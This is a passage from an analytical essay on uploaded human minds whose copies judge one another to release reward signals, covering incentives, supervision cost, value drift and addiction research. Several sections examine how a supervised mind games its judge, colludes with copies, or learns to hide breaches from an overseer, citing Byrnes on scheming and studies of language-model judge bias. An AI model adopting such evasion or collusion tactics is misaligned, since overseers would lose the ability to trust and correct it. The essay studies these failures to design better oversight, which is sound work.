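A fixed reward is simple and leaves the two copies little to argue about, but it gives the worker almost no reason to do better than the standard requires. Suppose extra care takes effort that the lawyer would accept only for at least 2 more units of reward, and it raises her chance of approval from 90 to 95 per cent. With a fixed reward of 10, the care brings her only 0.5 more on average, so she does without it. Suppose instead that the judge gives 7 for adequate work and 10 for excellent work, and the care raises her chance of an excellent verdict from 10 to 90 per cent. The care then brings her 2.4 more on average, which is enough to justify the effort. This requires a judge who can reliably tell excellent work from adequate work, so a fixed reward is still better for tasks that are simply done right or wrong, such as copying records.

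The condition for working also gives the smallest sufficient reward, *c*/(*p* − *q*), which is about 5.7 with the better judge. It makes sense to stay fairly close to this minimum. A larger reward makes honest work more attractive but also gives the worker more reason to attack the lock or deceive the judge.

Her brain may not set a useful limit on its own. In Breton and colleagues' model, the rewarding effect of each burst levels off as the pulses become more frequent, so beyond some point raising the frequency adds little. This limits how rewarding a single burst can be, but not how many bursts the animal wants. *Operant Self-Stimulation* reports no sign that the mice had had enough, and the rats that pressed until they collapsed suggest that some animals never do. The judge therefore needs a daily ceiling, perhaps eight rewards of 10. Once the lawyer has earned them, she gets no further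 reward for working through the evening.

The signal should also act as an ordinary reward that the worker can learn to expect. If the program set her prediction error directly, the value she places on checking contracts could keep rising even though each reward stayed under its ceiling.

### What supervision costs

Hanson estimates that the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range. On that basis, these are the computing costs for each worker, counting an unsupervised upload at normal speed as 1:

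| Arrangement | Computing cost per worker |
|---|---|
| No judge | 1 |
| Judge reviews six minutes of each hour | 1.1 |
| Three judges each review six minutes of each hour | 1.3 |
| Judge watches everything | 2 |

A judge who watches everything will probably catch more idling, but this may not change the worker's decision. She will work if doing so raises her chance of approval by at least 0.4. If six minutes of reading raises it by 0.7 and constant watching raises it by 0.85, both are enough, but constant watching adds ten times as much to the bill.

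The absolute amount of computation is much harder to estimate. Sotala cites a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ calculations per second for running one upload in real time. The six-minute judge would add between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴, which is a tenth of the upload's computation at either end of the range. These ranges are so wide that nobody can say how much money either copy would cost.

If cost is proportional to speed, a judge who releases rewards should run fast, because the worker then gets the verdict sooner at no extra cost. Six minutes of the judge's thought takes an hour at a tenth of normal speed and 36 seconds at ten times normal speed. The supervisor in Armok's thread would probably have run slower than the copies it supervised, which might be enough to notice that a copy was reading the wrong website but would delay rewards.

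A judge that needs six minutes to review an hour of one worker's output can serve ten workers. At normal speed it would be busy the whole time, and if all ten handed in their work together, the last would wait 54 minutes for its review to begin. The workers could finish at staggered times, or the judge could run ten times faster and review all ten in six minutes. Either way, the judge would spend an hour of its own time reading for every hour that each of them worked, with no reward. Because it is a copy of the lawyer, who never liked reading contracts, it may begin to skim.

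Random inspection looks like another way to save money, but it weakens the incentive. Suppose the judge reviews only a fraction *s* of the hours, chosen at random, and releases the reward automatically for the others. The condition becomes

s(p − q)R > c

If the better judge reviews one hour in ten, the left side is 0.7, far below the cost of 4. The reward would have to exceed 57 to make up for this. With a reward of 10, the judge has to review at least 58 per cent of the hours. Reviewing every hour briefly is therefore better than reviewing one hour in ten thoroughly, as long as a brief review is usually enough to tell work from idling.

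### One judge or several

As a permanent supervising copy gets to know the worker, it learns which of its early judgments were wrong and which new excuses she has invented since the fork. But it also spends all its time checking someone else's work, and its aims may gradually drift from hers.

If the copies take turns, neither has to judge forever. One participant in Armok's thread liked the idea of rotating copies between fun and work, so that someone was always working. The lawyer's copies could switch roles every week, and each would remember how it felt to wait for a verdict. Each would also know that the other would soon be judging it, which gives both a reason to be lenient. The copies would remain separate people when they switched, because, as another participant pointed out, nobody knows how to merge two copies so that the result has both sets of memories.

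A panel can be much more accurate than a single judge. The poor judge approves good work 90 per cent of the time and idling 60 per cent of the time. If three such judges make their mistakes independently and all must approve, good work passes about 73 per cent of the time and idling about 22 per cent. With a reward of 10, working is then worth 3.3 and idling 2.2, so the worker again does better by working. But the judges are copies of one person and will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agree, the lawyer pays for two extra judges without any gain in accuracy. They would be more independent if they started from snapshots taken years apart, or if one of them was a copy of somebody else.

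The last option is to restart the judge from a snapshot for each review. Hanson expects uploads to use short-lived copies for tasks such as auditing, because these can examine private information without carrying it away. Shulman suggests regularly returning monitors to saved states and giving each member of a monitoring team its own way to raise an alarm. A restarted judge is as rested as when it was saved, applies the same standard every time, and can't befriend the worker over repeated reviews. But it also can't remember earlier reviews, so an excuse that fools it once will fool it again.

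Written notes could solve that problem, provided the worker doesn't write them. The lawyer might run one judge for a month, have it record what it has learned, and start the next from the tested snapshot with those notes. This keeps most of the advantages of both a permanent judge and a fresh one. Ending the old judge after its month might still be morally wrong, whatever the practical benefits.

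### Stopping the arrangement

The supervisor in Armok's thread would suspend any copy that was wasting time, because the copy could finish its reading later. The lawyer's copies also need the power to suspend the reward arrangement while both copies keep running.

The worker can be given the power to stop the arrangement if stopping only switches the reward off. Stopping would then be worth 0 to her, less than the 5 she gets by working or the 2 she gets by idling, so she would have little reason to stop just to avoid a contract. If stopping gave her back control of the signal, it would be worth 10, and she would stop every day instead of working. The program should therefore keep the signal locked for some time after the arrangement ends, or disconnect it from her reward circuits.

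The worker might never choose to stop if she wanted her next reward as badly as the woman with the thalamic electrode wanted hers. The judge should therefore be able to stop the arrangement too, and so should an outsider whom either copy can contact without the other's permission. The outsider matters most if the judge behaves badly, for example by withholding rewards for good work.

An expiry date would protect a worker who could not bring herself to ask for help. The arrangement might end after thirty days unless both copies renewed it, with the worker deciding only after several days without reward. If she still seemed too eager to renew, someone could start a third copy from a snapshot taken before her first reward, show it the month's record, and let it decide instead.

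## How the judging could fail

### Gaming the judge

A participant in Armok's thread imagined copies of one person competing for computer time. The copies would understand the measure they were competing on as well as the person who chose it, so they would know how to game it. The lawyer's worker copy has the same advantage. Although the judge can use the memories they share to see through her excuses, she can also use them to work out which excuse it would believe.

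Gaming the judge means getting its approval without doing the work well. The worker might remember that when she is tired she reads the first two pages of a contract and the payment clauses, and trusts the rest. The judge is her copy and may do the same, so she could check only those parts and add scholarly notes in the margin. People do this for much weaker rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils in her geography classes the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating.

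A stronger reward can make gaming more attractive. Suppose that honest checking takes the worker 4 units of effort and the judge approves it 90 per cent of the time. The judge sometimes rejects good work because it can look bad, for instance when the worker admits that she can't tell what a clause means. Gaming takes 6 units, since she has to study the judge and hide what she is doing, but it succeeds 98 per cent of the time because she is aiming only at the verdict. If the reward for approval is worth more than 25 units to her, gaming leaves her better off on average.

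| Reward | Value of working | Value of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 25 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 50 | 41 | 43 |

Elaborate gaming takes 2 more units of effort than honest work and raises her chance of approval by 0.08, so it becomes the better choice once the reward is above 2/0.08, or 25. A crude trick that takes 2 units of effort and succeeds 60 per cent of the time is better than honest work at a reward of 6 (an expected net gain of 1.6 against 1.4) but worse at a reward of 10 (4 against 5). Raising the reward therefore discourages crude tricks but encourages elaborate ones, which are harder to notice.

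Learning to fool the judge can also be worth the initial effort. If it takes 20 units of effort once and each contract then takes only 3, the worker gains 1.8 per contract over honest work at a reward of 10, and has made up for the initial effort by the twelfth. An episode of the podcast AXRP (2025) discusses a way to remove this incentive from AI systems. The overseer rewards each step according to whether it approves of that step, and the system is not trained on later rewards. Training then doesn't encourage steps whose usefulness the overseer cannot see, even if they would lead to a great deal of reward next month. The lawyer's judge could likewise refuse to reward anything whose purpose it does not understand. But the worker can still look forward to next month's rewards, and nobody can train her not to. Her impatience may offer some protection, as she might put off studying the judge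 just as she puts off the contracts.

The judge should become suspicious if its approvals rise while clients complain as much as before, or if the worker finds planted mistakes only on the pages the judge usually reads. The best remedy is probably an outside reader. Suppose a specialist reads one contract in five, chosen after the worker has handed it in, and the judge withholds the reward for that contract until the specialist has finished. If the specialist always spots gaming and never faults honest work, gaming succeeds only about 78 per cent of the time. Gaming then takes more effort than honest work and succeeds less often, so raising the reward no longer favours it.

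### Work that the judge does not measure

A worker who has no wish to deceive anyone can still neglect whatever the judge does not reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom, both economists, wanted to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output. In their model an agent divides her effort, *t*, among several tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect measures of the results. In a simple case with one measure, where pay rises by α for each unit measured and has a fixed part β, the arrangement is worth this much to the agent:

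αμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

Here μ(*t*) is the measurement she can expect from her effort, *C*(*t*) is what the effort costs her, *r* is her dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The last term is how much worse off she is because her pay depends on luck, and it quadruples when α doubles.

For their main results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that how tired the worker gets depends only on her total effort, not on how she divides it between tasks. If the employer pays for one task and not the other, she gains by moving her hours to the one that pays. They conclude that pay should be tied less strongly to an activity when the activities that compete with it are harder to measure. Sometimes the best α is zero, which is a fixed wage. Their example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expect to make teachers drill the tested skills and neglect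 curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well.

Suppose the lawyer has to check the figures in her contracts and think about whether the clauses protect the client. Her judge can quickly verify only her work on the figures. Each of the first four hours on figures is worth 2 to the client; after that, the figures are right and further hours add nothing. The first hour on clauses is worth 10. Unsupervised, she spends two hours on figures and one on clauses, and the client gets 14. If the judge rewards her only for figures, she may spend all eight hours on them, and the client gets 8, less than before even though she works more than twice as long.

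This would look like success to the judge. The first signs of trouble would be changes the judge does not count, such as shorter letters to clients or fewer questions about what a clause is for. A fixed wage would not solve this, because it requires someone who will do a reasonable amount of work without further incentive, and the lawyer wanted a judge because she would not work that way.

Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results suits uploads better. They find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and give stronger incentives in the first job, even if the two workers are identical to begin with, as two copies are. One copy could check figures for a strong reward, and the other could read clauses for a weak one. They also show that restrictions can substitute for pay, since an employer can make a task more attractive by removing the alternatives.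 The copy reading clauses has the weaker reward, so it would need a stricter block on the encyclopedia than the copy checking figures.

This theory is about people who respond to pay they can foresee. It fits some facts about employment, for example that newspapers may pay freelancers by the word but staff reporters a fixed wage. A reward signal could also shift the lawyer's attention through reinforcement, without any calculation by her.

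### Learning not to get caught

A worker might also come to game the judge without ever planning to. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that a mind trained on visible behaviour alone will learn to look good. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the mind visibly does and on the state of the world. His subject is future AI that learns in roughly the way a brain does, so the argument should also bear on uploads. It runs as follows:

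1. A mind can learn a rule from reward and punishment only by sometimes breaking it.
2. No judge notices every breach.
3. The judge therefore reinforces "follow the rule" inconsistently, but reinforces "follow the rule unless you can get away with breaking it" every time.
4. Over time, the mind comes to be motivated by the second.

The lawyer's worker copy might report that she has read every clause when she has skipped one in twenty. If the judge rewards her anyway, she may skip one in ten next week.

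Planted mistakes may not cure her of this. Byrnes recommends such traps as a check but doubts that they change what a mind wants. He imagines a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished after several attempts to escape. Then, during a riot, the guards are dead, the door is open, and a bus is waiting to take prisoners abroad. The prisoner still wants to leave, because the punishments only taught him which attempts fail. Similarly, a worker who misses a planted mistake may only learn what planted mistakes look like.

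Byrnes argues that a mind could learn a rule with an exception for unwatched moments, even though a simpler rule might seem easier to learn, because learning systems already handle such exceptions. A program playing Pac-Man, for example, learns to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. He concedes that an overseer about as capable as the mind it oversees might keep the problem from going very far. A judge copied from the worker fits that description, though it would still miss some breaches.

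An upload also differs from the minds Byrnes is writing about because the judge's reward would not be her only one. Byrnes thinks the human drives behind morality and self-image respond to a person's thoughts as well as her behaviour, which may be why people can feel ashamed of a lie nobody has noticed. The worker starts with whatever conscience the lawyer had. Byrnes's argument therefore gives a reason to expect some pressure toward concealment in an upload, but does not show that the pressure would outweigh her conscience. A larger reward from the judge would presumably increase the pressure.

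If the judge could read the worker's mental state, it could reward her for believing that she had done the work properly. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes treats human social instincts as evidence that some reward functions avoid producing ruthless minds, though he says he does not have all the answers. In response to his argument about visible behaviour, one reader objected that a mind could also learn to fake the inner signs of sincerity. Rewarding the feeling of concentration has the same problem. The worker might learn not to think about the clauses she had skipped, and then sincerely believe that she had finished.

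Mind-reading would be more reliable if its results never affected the reward, because the worker would then get no practice in passing the test. If a rare inspection found her deceiving the judge, the copies could end the arrangement, or reset her to a snapshot from before the deception began, so that she lost what she had learned about deceiving. But if they did this often enough, they would end up keeping whichever version of the worker hid her deception best.

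### Shared blind spots

A judge copied from the worker shares her blind spots, such as the tax clause that she has never understood. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured a similar effect in language models that solved problems and then checked solutions. They define the gain from a checker as

gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

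Across nine sets of problems, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from a different family check them. The gain shrank as the solver and the checker became more alike. Lu and colleagues suspect that the strongest models gained little from checking themselves partly because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. A careful worker who rereads her contracts may already have caught most of the mistakes her copy would catch.

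Suppose that the lawyer checks 100 contracts and gets 80 right. Of the 20 she gets wrong, 15 contain the tax clause and 5 contain careless slips. Her judge catches only the slips and approves 95 contracts, of which 84 per cent are right, up from 80 per cent without a judge. A tax specialist who caught the 15 but missed the slips would approve 85 contracts, of which 94 per cent are right, a gain of 14 percentage points instead of 4.

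Despite the blind spot, the judge can still motivate her, because it can see that she has worked. But it will also reward her for the tax mistakes, which may make her more confident in them. If outsiders keep finding the same kind of error in approved contracts, a specialist is needed.

A copy might also favour her work because it is hers. The closest data come from language models, and they are mixed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) counted how often models wrongly passed answers that had failed objective tests. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, though it made few errors overall. Some models showed no such bias, and on another set of tasks a panel of five different models reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. In *Are LLM Evaluators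 Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) attribute most apparent favouritism to uncertainty. When they replaced a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, the judge often preferred that one too, which accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured bias on average. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models to score sets of story ideas. After adjusting for the quality of each set and the severity of each judge, they found no self-preference when the judges did not know who had chosen a set. But labelling a set as the judge's own, instead of another model's, raised the score by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, whoever had chosen it. This suggests mixing the worker's contracts with other people's and removing the names, although a copy might recognise her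 style. The evidence is weak for uploads, since these judges had no shared life with the author and nothing to gain from the verdict, and most of the models Roytburg and colleagues tested were fairly old.

### Boredom and sympathy

A bored judge may approve some contracts without reading them, which affects the worker's incentives in the same way as random inspection. With a reward of 10 and the better judge from the last section, the worker does better by idling if she knows that the judge skips more than about 42 per cent of her hours. A log of how long the judge spends on each contract would give some warning. Including deliberately bad contracts would give more warning, because the lawyer knows in advance that the judge should refuse them.

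Sympathy could be harder to guard against, because the judge may have good reasons for it. It remembers how it feels to work on the contracts, and it knows that withholding an expected reward will hurt. Approving has no immediate downside for the judge. The better judge mistakenly approves idling 20 per cent of the time. If it also approves another 30 per cent out of kindness, idling is approved 50 per cent of the time, and working is no longer worth more to the worker than idling.

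The lawyer should worry if the judge's approvals depend more on the messages that come with the contracts than on the contracts themselves. The lawyer could have the judge decide before it reads any message. The judge also needs another way to be kind, such as the power to give the worker a day off without reward. It could then give her the time off she needs when she is ill or grieving, without pretending that she has worked.

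### Collusion and power

The two copies might agree to cheat together. The worker cannot stimulate the judge's reward circuits, but if they switch roles every week, she can promise to be lenient when her turn comes. Such a deal would recreate self-held reward, with the added expense of running two copies. Suppose honest work is worth 5 an hour to the worker and careful reading is worth −0.4 an hour to the judge. Each copy then averages 2.3 an hour across both roles. If each approves the other without reading anything, the worker gets 10 an hour for doing nothing and the judge gets 0, so each averages 5. Collusion is then better for both unless each values an hour's finished checking at more than 2.7.

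Restricting the copies' messages may not stop them from trading leniency, because two copies of one person could both think of the bargain and each expect the other to keep it. If refusals stop soon after the copies first switch roles, that could be a sign of such a bargain. With three copies, the first could judge the second, the second the third, and the third the first, so none could directly repay its own judge. All three could still decide to be lenient, so someone who wants the contracts checked and gets no reward from the program would have to look at some of the contracts.

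A judge might instead enjoy its position. It controls what may be the strongest pleasure in another person's life, and that person may plead with it. It could start adding conditions after the worker has finished, or expect favours unrelated to contracts. It might also be harsh because it is ashamed of sharing the worker's habits. Nobody can test how common this would be among uploads. Harshness would defeat the purpose just as leniency would. If the judge's approval of good work fell from 90 to 50 per cent, with idling still at 20, then (*p* − *q*)*R* would be 3, too little to outweigh the effort of working, and the worker would give up.

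The worker would probably be the first to notice if the judging went wrong, so she needs a way to complain. The judge should explain each refusal by referring to the standard agreed beforehand, and the worker should be able to appeal to a copy started from a snapshot taken before the fork. That copy has never held power over her, and it knows what the lawyer originally meant by good work. A fixed term for each judge would also help, particularly as the two copies diverge.

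### Who motivates the judge

If the lawyer needs a judge to make her work, the judge may need another judge to make it read, and so on. The usual answer is that judging is shorter and easier than working. At nine, the lawyer will not work because the unpleasantness, 4, outweighs the 3 that finished work is worth to her that far in advance. If each minute is equally unpleasant, the judge's six minutes of reading have an unpleasantness of only 0.4. The judge also wants the contracts finished, and if careful reading brings it even a seventh of that 3, it has reason enough to read without a reward. This is less certain at the end of a long day, when each contract is more tedious than the last.

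Even if every judge did need a judge, the regress need not be expensive. Suppose that each one takes a fraction *f* of the time of the copy it supervises. The whole chain then uses

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f)

times the computing of the worker alone. With *f* at 0.1, an endless chain would cost only about 11 per cent more than an unsupervised worker, and the second judge would need just 36 seconds for each hour of work. If each judge has to redo everything, as with a difficult proof, *f* is 1 and the sum has no limit.

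A second judge could hardly tell in 36 seconds whether the first had read a contract properly. If some of the contracts were deliberately bad, a simple program could check the first judge instead by counting how many of those it approved, and the chain of judges could end there. Both the judge and the worker might learn to recognise the planted contracts, so someone would have to keep inventing new ones.

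All this addresses only laziness. A judge that sympathizes with the worker, has made a bargain with her or enjoys refusing her may willingly do the six minutes of reading and still judge unfairly, and more copies of the same person might share the same inclinations. The chain of judges has to end with someone who has a separate reason to care about the result. The contract lawyer has clients who will stop paying if the contracts are bad, but the novelist may have no one like that until the book is finished and somebody else reads it.

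## How paid-for motivation changes values

Even if the lawyer's judge approved every sound contract and refused every bad one, her worker copy would still end up wanting different things, because the reward motivates the copy by making her value work more. If such a change in what a mind wants or cares about lasts, it is called value drift.

### Seven sessions

In the standard learning rule, the value of an activity moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the reward it has just brought:

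new V = V + η(r − V)

Here *V* is the learned value, *r* is the reward, η is the fraction, and *r* − *V* is the prediction error. Suppose the lawyer values a session of work at 2 and an evening with friends at 6. The judge now gives a reward of 10 for each session of work, and η is 0.1. After the first session, the value of work is 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.8.

| Rewarded sessions | Value of work | Value of friends |
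|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.17 | 6 |
| 6 | 5.75 | 6 |
| 7 | 6.17 | 6 |
| 30 | 9.66 | 6 |

After seven sessions she would rather work than see her friends, although they are as good company as before and the judge has never mentioned them. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows what fraction η would fit an upload. If η were 0.05, she would come to prefer work after 14 sessions.

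Suppose the reward stops after 30 sessions, and a session of work again brings only 2. The value of work then falls a tenth of the way toward 2 each time she works, and after seven more sessions it is 5.66, below the value of time with her friends. The rule changes the value of work only when she works, so if she now spends her free evenings with friends, it will stay at 5.66 until something makes her work again. Some of this leftover value may be welcome, since it could still get her to work when the alternative is the encyclopedia.

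Other losses would be harder to reverse. If she has turned down invitations for months, an evening with the same friends may bring 4 instead of the 6 it used to bring. Even if she returned to her old order of preference, she could still have lost the friendships.

### Habits, desires and considered values

A single number for the value of work doesn't capture the important differences between habits, desires and considered values. A worker who checks contracts might open the first one at nine out of habit. She might have a desire to check contracts, and plan her day around it. Or it might be a considered value, if she believes, after thinking about everything she cares about, that contracts deserve more of her life than friends do.

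Experimenters distinguish habits from desires by making the outcome unpleasant. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes a rat that presses a lever for cheese. The experimenter pairs cheese with a drug that causes nausea, so that the rat comes to find cheese disgusting. If the rat was pressing because it expected cheese, it will stop, but if it was pressing from habit, it will carry on. Animals usually stop if they have had little training, but not if they have had a lot.

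The judge could run a similar test by telling the worker that a client has cancelled and that checking his contracts will earn nothing. If she checks them anyway, she is probably acting from habit. If she leaves them alone but asks for other contracts, she is probably acting from desire. Neither result shows her considered values. To learn those, someone would have to ask her whether she is glad to want what she wants, preferably when no reward is close. She might choose contracts over friends every evening and still think it a mistake, like an addict who wants to stop.

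How strong a desire appears can also depend on the test. Redish describes rats that would press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin, yet reliably chose saccharin when they could have either. He suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems. A worker who puts in twelve hours a day for the reward might therefore still choose her friends over it, so the lawyer should offer her that choice before concluding that the worker's preferences have changed.

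### A value that keeps rising

Under the standard rule, the value of work can never exceed the reward, because the error shrinks to zero. In a 2004 paper, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked what would happen if a drug added something to the error that no expectation could cancel. He assumed that dopamine carries the error, and cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine directly. If delays and later rewards are left out, his version of the rule is

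new V = V + η × max(r − V + D, D)

where *D* is the drug's contribution. However high the value climbs, the error never falls below *D*, so every dose raises the value further.

In Redish's simulations, *D* is one fortieth of the ordinary reward, or 0.25 on the lawyer's scale. A *D* of this size makes little difference at first but a large difference later.

| Rewarded sessions | Value of work, ordinary reward | Value of work, with *D* = 0.25 |
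|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.17 | 6.30 |
| 34 | 9.78 | 10.02 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 11.67 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 34.17 |

A judge who saw only the first month would have no warning of what came later. In Redish's model, a large enough alternative reward can still compete with the drug, but the longer the agent has used the drug, the larger the alternative must be. His simulated agents cut back on both drugs and natural rewards when the price rose, but only about half as steeply on drugs.

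Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value grows without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1 per cent less effective with each dose, all the values stayed finite and the agents behaved much as before. A faithful upload would presumably adapt too, unless its engineers left out the mechanism or made the signal too strong for it to offset.

He also warned that these learning rules poorly describe what happens when reward stops. Dopamine neurons respond much less to a missing reward than to an unexpected one, and an animal that has stopped responding can start again, which simple decay does not explain. Seven sessions may therefore be too few for the lawyer to recover, and a worker who seems to have lost her attachment to contracts might regain it quickly.

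### Experiments on the runaway model

According to the model, a drug that always produces a prediction error should abolish blocking, which is the failure to learn about a second cue when a first cue already predicts the reward. If a tone reliably precedes food and the experimenter then adds a light, the animal learns little about the light. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that cues present together share a single prediction, so once the tone predicts the food, there is no error from which to learn about the light. With the drug, there would still be an error, so a piece of music playing when the worker's reward arrived could acquire value even if she already expected the reward.

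The first test went against Redish's model. In 2007 Panlilio and colleagues found ordinary blocking in rats when cocaine was the reward. In 2010 Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then took one lever away and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should gain value with every dose, however small. The rats instead behaved as though the smaller doses had disappointed them.

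A third experiment, reported in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014), is harder to interpret. It used 134 rats, some of which received food and others nicotine. To measure how much a rat valued a cue, the experimenters let it press a lever that switched the cue on. Another lever did nothing, so a rat that didn't care about the cue would press each lever half the time. With food, rats that already had a cue for the reward made 59 per cent of their presses for the second cue, and the others made 69 per cent, which suggests that the first cue had partly blocked learning about the second. With nicotine the figures were 57 and 55 per cent, so there was no sign of blocking. But neither nicotine group clearly valued the second cue, so the rats may not have learned enough about it for blocking to show.

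Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue, which made 74 per cent of their presses for the second. In his 2021 account, Redish takes this as support for his model in a susceptible minority. He also says that most of the rats showed normal blocking with nicotine, but the original paper reports no blocking in the nicotine group as a whole. The claim about a susceptible minority rests on only seven rats, though it fits a wider pattern he describes, in which most animals with access to a drug still seek it less when it becomes harder to get and a few will do almost anything for it.

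Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far, in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*. They recorded from individual dopamine neurons in rats that had learned to associate one tone with sugar water and another with remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. Under Redish's model, the drug's tone should come to produce a much larger response than the sugar's. But the 21 neurons responded about equally to both, even though the rats would work harder for the drug.

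In a second experiment, one sound signaled plain water and another signaled water with the drug. Rats previously exposed to the drug were quicker and more accurate when they heard the drug's sound, and their neurons responded slightly more to it. The neurons of rats that had only ever received salt water in place of the drug showed the same slight difference, so the drug can't explain it. However, the drug-exposed rats' neurons responded more strongly than the other rats' neurons to nearly everything in the task, including the lever and the plain water. One exposed rat took no special interest in the drug's sound, and its neurons resembled those of the unexposed rats.

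Lehmann and colleagues propose that opioids strengthen the response to every important cue in the place where the animal takes them. If a strong reward signal did this to an upload, the encyclopedia would become more attractive too, so contracts might gain no advantage over other temptations. That is a guess, since the study used male rats on an opioid and the judge would be stimulating a circuit directly. Still, the evidence now makes a value that rises forever look unlikely for most minds, though it might rise dangerously far in some.

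The lawyer could find out how susceptible she is by trying the reward on one copy first. But if she were one of the few susceptible people, the trial would produce an addicted copy of her.

### Reward and interest in the work

The learning rule predicts that work will drift back toward its old value of 2 once the reward stops. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether it might fall below that. In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle, some for a reward and some without one. The experimenter then leaves the room and secretly measures how long each person keeps working on it when there is no reward to gain.

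*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. In it, an effect of −0.40 means that rewarded people scored 0.40 standard deviations below unrewarded people.

| Type of reward | Effect on what people freely chose to do afterwards | Effect on the interest they reported |
|---|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
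| For finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For doing well | −0.28 | Not significant |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

An effect of −0.36 is modest, putting the average rewarded person below about 64 per cent of the unrewarded. Deci and his colleagues think people lose interest when a reward makes them feel controlled by somebody else. By that account, a worker whose reward circuits are controlled solely by a judge seems likely to lose interest, although the lawyer chose the arrangement herself.

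Cameron and Pierce (1994), in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, combined 96 experiments and concluded that reward does not reduce interest overall. They found one harmful case, an expected reward just for doing a task, and judged its effect minimal. Deci and his colleagues disagreed, partly because the analysis included dull tasks. They argued that people cannot lose an interest they never had, so including dull tasks hides the loss of interest in more interesting ones.

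In 2001, Cameron, Banko and Pierce distinguished dull tasks from interesting ones. They found that rewards for dull tasks made people more likely to return to them. On interesting tasks, expected tangible rewards did harm when they depended only loosely on how well people did, but did no harm and sometimes helped when they depended closely on the quality of the work. The two camps still disagreed about performance rewards, but their views on dull tasks and praise were now close.

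A later review by Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, covers 183 studies from schools, workplaces and sport. It found that incentives better predicted how much people did, while interest better predicted how well they did it. Interest also mattered less to performance when incentives were tied directly to performance.

These results suggest treating the lawyer's two jobs differently. She finds contracts dull, so she has little interest to lose, and a rewarded month might even leave her slightly more willing to check them. The risk is greatest with her novel, because she cares about it and its quality is hard to judge. The judge might do better to praise good chapters and use the reward signal only for contracts. But the experiments mostly used small rewards over short periods, so they are weak evidence about months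 of direct stimulation, which might outweigh the effect or make it much worse.

### Four ways for goals to change

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, is about future AI, but it uses the human brain as one of its models, and the four kinds of goal change it describes apply easily to uploads.

- Motivation drift is a change in what a mind wants, as when somebody learns to like mushrooms.
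- Representation drift is a change in how a mind understands the things it wants. A person who decides that cows are pets will start protecting cows, with no change in how much she values pets.
- Motivation hacking is deliberate editing of the system that assigns value.
- Representation hacking is deliberately arranging to perceive a goal as achieved. A mind that values rabbits might fill a simulation with them and neglect the living ones.

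The first kind of change happens because whatever reliably predicts a reward becomes rewarding itself, which is how people come to want money. The judge's approval comes immediately before every reward, so the worker may come to want it for its own sake. This differs from gaming the judge, because she could want approval badly and still earn all of it honestly. The trouble would show in what she does outside the arrangement, where she might bring the judge letters that nobody asked it to read, or stop writing the novel because no one will approve a chapter this week.

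Motivation drift can also change considered values. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who loses his faith but still believes he should help the poor, and finds new reasons for it. They think this happens because helping has acquired value of its own. The lawyer took up checking contracts to pay for time to write. If she still wants to check them once she has enough money, she may come to believe that legal work has dignity and that she always thought so.

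Herd and colleagues argue that fixing the worker's goals so that reward can't change them would make representation drift more dangerous. A human mind values many things for their own sake besides the original goal, and these keep its behaviour steady when its understanding of that goal changes. A mind with one fixed goal lacks this protection. Suppose engineers lock the value of "time with friends" at 6, but the worker keeps learning what a friend is. The judge remembers her childhood and messages her all day. If she comes to count those messages as time with friends, the value will stay at 6 even though she sees nobody.

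Hibbard's protection against wireheading also requires far more computation, because it judges every plan by its predicted consequences instead of learning which actions have been rewarded before. People judge only some decisions this way. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a mind would choose its thoughts by learning from past rewards and its actions by predicting consequences. They have no experiments showing that these trade-offs are unavoidable, and they say that more specific designs might change their conclusions. An upload has fewer options because it starts with a human motivation system. Its values can drift as a human's do, and any lock on them would be an addition to a brain that nobody fully understands.

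### The judge drifts too

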